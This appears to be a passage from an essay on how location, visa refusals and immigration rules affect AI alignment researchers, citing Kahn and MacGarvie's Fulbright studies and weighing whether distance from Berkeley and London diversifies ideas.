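Equipment alone can't explain why birthplace matters as much as it does in the olympiad results, since mathematicians, like alignment theorists, need little equipment beyond a computer and an internet connection. But a talented mathematician in a poor country may be unable to find a job that pays for research. A personal grant solves that problem, so a funded theorist should lose less than these averages suggest.

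Kahn and MacGarvie's favourable finding about rich countries may not apply to alignment. A chemist who returned to Germany or Canada would have found established departments with many other chemists, but an alignment theorist there might have no colleague within several hundred kilometres. In this field, distance from Berkeley and London probably matters more than the country's wealth, so a theorist in a wealthy city with no alignment group could be in a position more like that of a chemist in a poor country.

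Remote collaboration is also easier now than when most of the Fulbright fellows started their careers, before cheap video calls and shared online documents. Kahn and MacGarvie's 2008 draft already cited studies finding that long-distance co-authorship was rising and that top universities were becoming less important in economics. Alignment theorists have gone further, holding much of their ordinary discussion in public online.

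Singh (2005), one of the studies they cite, found that being in the same region added little to the flow of knowledge between inventors who already had close ties. If alignment works the same way, a theorist may need to be in Berkeley to make contacts but not to keep them. Three months at a programme like Pivotal's, followed by remote work, might then bring much of the benefit of a permanent move. But somebody who can't get even a visitor visa couldn't make contacts this way.

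Other research in their review found that location matters most at the start of a career. Exclusion is therefore most likely to hurt newcomers who have no references and don't yet know which problems are worth working on. Kosoy can direct a team from Israel because researchers elsewhere already know her work, but a student who has only written two forum posts can't expect the same attention.

Immigration rules affect where scientists live even when they don't ban anyone outright. In 2018, Kahn and MacGarvie found that limits on green cards by country of origin discourage foreign PhD graduates from staying in the United States. An Indian theorist facing a wait of years for a green card might leave without ever being refused one.

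None of this measures how location affects research in alignment theory. The field is small, and paper counts are a poor measure of work that often appears as forum posts. The most useful comparison would probably be between people accepted by MATS or Pivotal who got a visa and those who were accepted but couldn't come. Even then, each cohort might have only a few people who couldn't come, and one exceptional researcher could change the result.

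### Could distance make ideas more varied?

If everyone in a young field lives in the same few neighbourhoods, they may come to share the same assumptions. This worry fits John Wentworth's case for independent research, and some donors have argued similarly for working away from these hubs. Sasha Cooper and his partner, who reviewed the Belgrade project on Manifund, liked it partly because they thought work in lower-income countries would make ideas more diverse.

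The argument is plausible, but living far away doesn't by itself make anyone think differently. Dovetail's fellows read Wentworth's posts together, and its leader noticed that many applicants already belonged in spirit to the LessWrong community. Someone in Belgrade who reads the same forum every day may have more in common with a Berkeley theorist than with a local computer scientist. A job in a university department with its own traditions, such as Kosoy's at the Technion, seems more likely to produce a different approach.

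There is better evidence that returning scientists spread ideas. *Do return requirements increase international knowledge diffusion* (Kahn and MacGarvie, 2016) compared 249 Fulbright fellows with 249 similar scientists who didn't have to leave. When the home country had a weak science base, scientists there cited the fellows' articles more often than the comparison group's. A theorist who goes home to Belgrade or Lagos might likewise introduce alignment to people who would never have read about it. That would benefit the home country and perhaps the field, though spreading ideas is different from producing new ones.

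Even if distance does help, visa refusals are a poor way to get the benefit. They don't select for unusual ideas, and they prevent the visits that might spread such ideas. A funder who wants more variety could pay theorists to work in places they like and cover their trips to the hubs.
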